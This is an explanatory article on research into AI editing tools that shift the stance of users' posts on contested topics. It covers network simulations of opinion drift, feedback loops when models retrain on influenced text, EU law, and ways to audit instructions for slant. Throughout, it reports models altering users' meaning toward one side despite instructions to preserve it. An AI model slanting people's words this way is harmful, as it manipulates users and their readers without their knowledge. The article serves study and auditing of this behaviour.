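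The researchers also ran simulations on part of Twitter's follower network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. A fixed share of users edited every post with Gemma 3 12B, and the researchers estimated its effect from their own data on edited posts. The users' average position on abortion was slightly against at the start, at about 0.45, and stayed against when nobody used Gemma. It became more favourable as more users did. With 60% using it, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

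That figure of 8.9 is the largest across many settings. In the simple formula, the ratio cannot exceed (1 − λ) ÷ λ, so reaching 8.9 would require a stubbornness λ of about 0.1 or less. The simulations don't follow the formula exactly, but their shifts also grew as users became less stubborn. A large ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large shift, because 8.9 times a tiny shift can still be small.

### How far to trust the model

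The basic model keeps each person's stubbornness fixed. In a variant, Tsirtsis and colleagues let people become less stubborn when their contacts disagreed with them, which weakened the pull towards the AI's side. They also let people with strong opinions use the tool less, which strengthened the pull. The size of the shift therefore depends on details of behaviour that haven't been measured.

The simulations also assume that people who use the tool accept every edit. This overstates how often people accept edits, though by less than it might seem. The writers studied by Röttger and colleagues seldom edited the AI's paragraph and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. If people in the worked example posted the edited version 63% of the time and their original otherwise, the final shift would fall from 0.057 to about 0.038.

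A bigger problem is that readers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues thought AI made people on both sides sound more extreme, whereas the simple f pulls everybody towards one point. Edits that push both sides outwards by the same amount would leave the average unchanged. The network result therefore requires the edits to have a net direction on each topic. Tsirtsis and colleagues found one with classifiers but haven't yet confirmed it with human readers.

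Another assumption, which the available evidence mostly supports, is that readers take an edited post at face value. In the same experiments, readers who didn't know which texts were AI-assisted shifted their own opinion 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale after reading an assisted paragraph than after reading an unaided one. The difference was 2.9 points for the most distorted paragraphs and not significant for the least distorted. Knowing about the AI may not change much either, judging by an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues on messages about four policies, reported in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. Readers might still grow wary if every post on their feed began to sound alike, which a single-session experiment can't test.

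The scores in the model also describe texts, not readers' opinions, so a post that goes from 0.70 to 0.97 doesn't necessarily move its readers by a corresponding amount. But the model also leaves out effects on writers. In the autocomplete experiments, writers drifted towards the suggestions they saw. The real effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the calculated one.

No field study has yet shown that AI editing or explaining shifts opinion across a population, though the Wachter team's headline could suggest otherwise. The closest experiments did not measure this effect. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in simulated feeds and found that summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*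 (2025) gave some of its 680 American participants AI feedback on their comments, or an AI conversation starter, in a realistic social media setting.

*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes a large experiment on Facebook that reduced how much reshared content people saw and found no effect on polarised opinions in surveys. This is only indirect evidence about slanted editing, because the experiment changed which posts people saw rather than how the posts were worded. But it suggests that real users may be more stubborn than some of the simulated ones.

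### When the AI learns from the opinions it influenced

The tool in this model never changes, whereas companies retrain commercial language models on new text, some of which people wrote after consulting an earlier version. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed this feedback loop mathematically in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, without data from real users.

In their model, everyone receives one noisy clue about some fact, such as how many people would use a Sunday library. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts. The best possible answer is the plain average of all the clues, and the researchers judge every arrangement by how far the final shared belief is from it. An AI aggregator collects people's current beliefs, gives some groups more weight than others, and returns a single answer that people mix into their own beliefs. It updates like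 this:

new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs.

A low ρ means the AI updates quickly, so it absorbs beliefs it has just helped to form and adds less and less independent information.

Even without an AI, groups that mostly talk among themselves distort the final belief. Suppose two-thirds of a town live in the centre and one-third in the villages, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone from their own area as to someone from the other. By Acemoglu and colleagues' formulas, the centre then has about 76% of the influence on the final belief. An AI could correct this by giving the villages more weight. But they proved that if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, essentially no choice of weights improves on having no AI across the whole range of plausible networks and habits of use, whereas some choices do if it updates more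 slowly.

This test is demanding because the weights have to help in every case, including extreme ones, so failing it doesn't mean that a fast-updating AI usually does harm. In this town, an AI whose training data came more than 80% from the centre would always make the shared belief less accurate, and the error would grow as the two areas became more separate. Giving the villages more than half the weight can help, but only when the areas are moderately separate. It overcorrects if they mix freely, and makes the belief less accurate again if they hardly mix.

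Acemoglu and colleagues also compared one global AI aggregator with several local ones, each trained on the people who know most about its topic. In the library case, villagers would know about the missing buses and people in the centre about how full the building gets. The shared belief was more accurate on both topics with local aggregators than with none, and replacing them with a single global one made it worse on at least one topic. This result depends partly on the assumptions that each local aggregator learns only from the informed group and that this group relies on it more than others do. A real local service would have to find out who is informed, and it could repeat the group's mistakes. The model leaves out such mistakes because everyone's clues in it are right on average.

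### What EU law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that slanting people's posts in this way is legal in the European Union and that existing laws are unlikely to prevent it. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* states this more firmly than the paper, which says it isn't clear how judges would rule.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains, although the paper describes it as not yet in force. Its duties have been taking effect in stages, and an amending regulation moved some of the dates in July 2026. The table lists the main current rules, with the researchers' reasons for doubting that each applies.

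| Rule | In effect? | Why it may not reach a slanted edit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: disclosing and marking AI content | Since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | It requires disclosure, not neutrality |
| AI Act: risk duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | A slant in users' posts probably doesn't count as a "systemic risk" |
| AI Act: high-risk rules for systems meant to influence votes | From 2 December 2027 | A polishing tool isn't meant to influence votes |
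| Digital Services Act: risk assessments by platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | Yes | It is unclear whether a slant harms "civic discourse" in the legal sense |

The December 2026 and 2027 dates come from AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator.

The disclosure rules come closest to the subject, but they contain wide exceptions. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of its guidelines on these rules in July, but left formal adoption until the translations were ready. According to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, the exceptions include routine spelling and grammar corrections, and AI text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it or has editorial control. A request to "improve my post" goes beyond routine correction, but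 a user who skims the result and publishes it might count as a reviewer. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study reviewed their paragraphs and usually left the distortions in.

The EU's transparency rules for AI-generated content require openness about AI but don't restrict what people use it for, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A label on a post about gun control could show readers that AI was involved, but not that the tool usually shifts such posts in favour of gun control.

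The Digital Services Act looks like the more promising legal route. It already requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, commission independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that further research would have to show that slanted edits cause such harm, which no field study has yet done. They also doubt that the EU would enforce the rules against large American companies.

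### What a platform or an auditor can measure

A platform may be able to limit the problem by offering a narrower tool. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that LinkedIn withdrew its "enhance your post" feature at the end of July 2026 and introduced one meant to proofread posts without changing the user's voice. This is a sensible step, but Röttger and colleagues point to evidence that models can alter meaning even when told to correct only the grammar, so an outside test would have to confirm that the new tool works as intended. Researchers with access to the data could also use the change as a natural experiment, comparing posts on contested subjects from before and after the switch.

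Every model in the study was told to preserve the user's meaning, so that instruction alone isn't enough. Choosing the least distorting of several drafts works better. Röttger and colleagues cut the exaggeration of writers' positions by 55% this way, though the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%. They were correcting exaggeration on both sides, so the method would still need testing on a shift in one direction.

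The owner of any such tool can run the comparison that exposed the guideline on X. This means running equal numbers of posts from each side of a topic through the tool with its full instructions, then removing one instruction at a time and running them again. The X audit needed only about 5,850 short claims. If two instructions independently produce the same slant, removing either one can fail to reveal it, so the auditor should also test the tool with no instructions. The platform's current instructions shouldn't serve as the neutral reference. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to audit models for ideological bias, used Grok 4's original system prompt as its neutral baseline, but the X audit found a slant in instructions that the same company had published.

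The results should be public and broken down by topic, because in an average over all topics a shift towards feminism could cancel out a shift against atheism. For each topic, a platform could publish the average shift, the share of posts that changed sides in each direction, and the date and model version of the test. Outsiders can repeat the test only if the company also publishes its instructions to the model, as xAI did.
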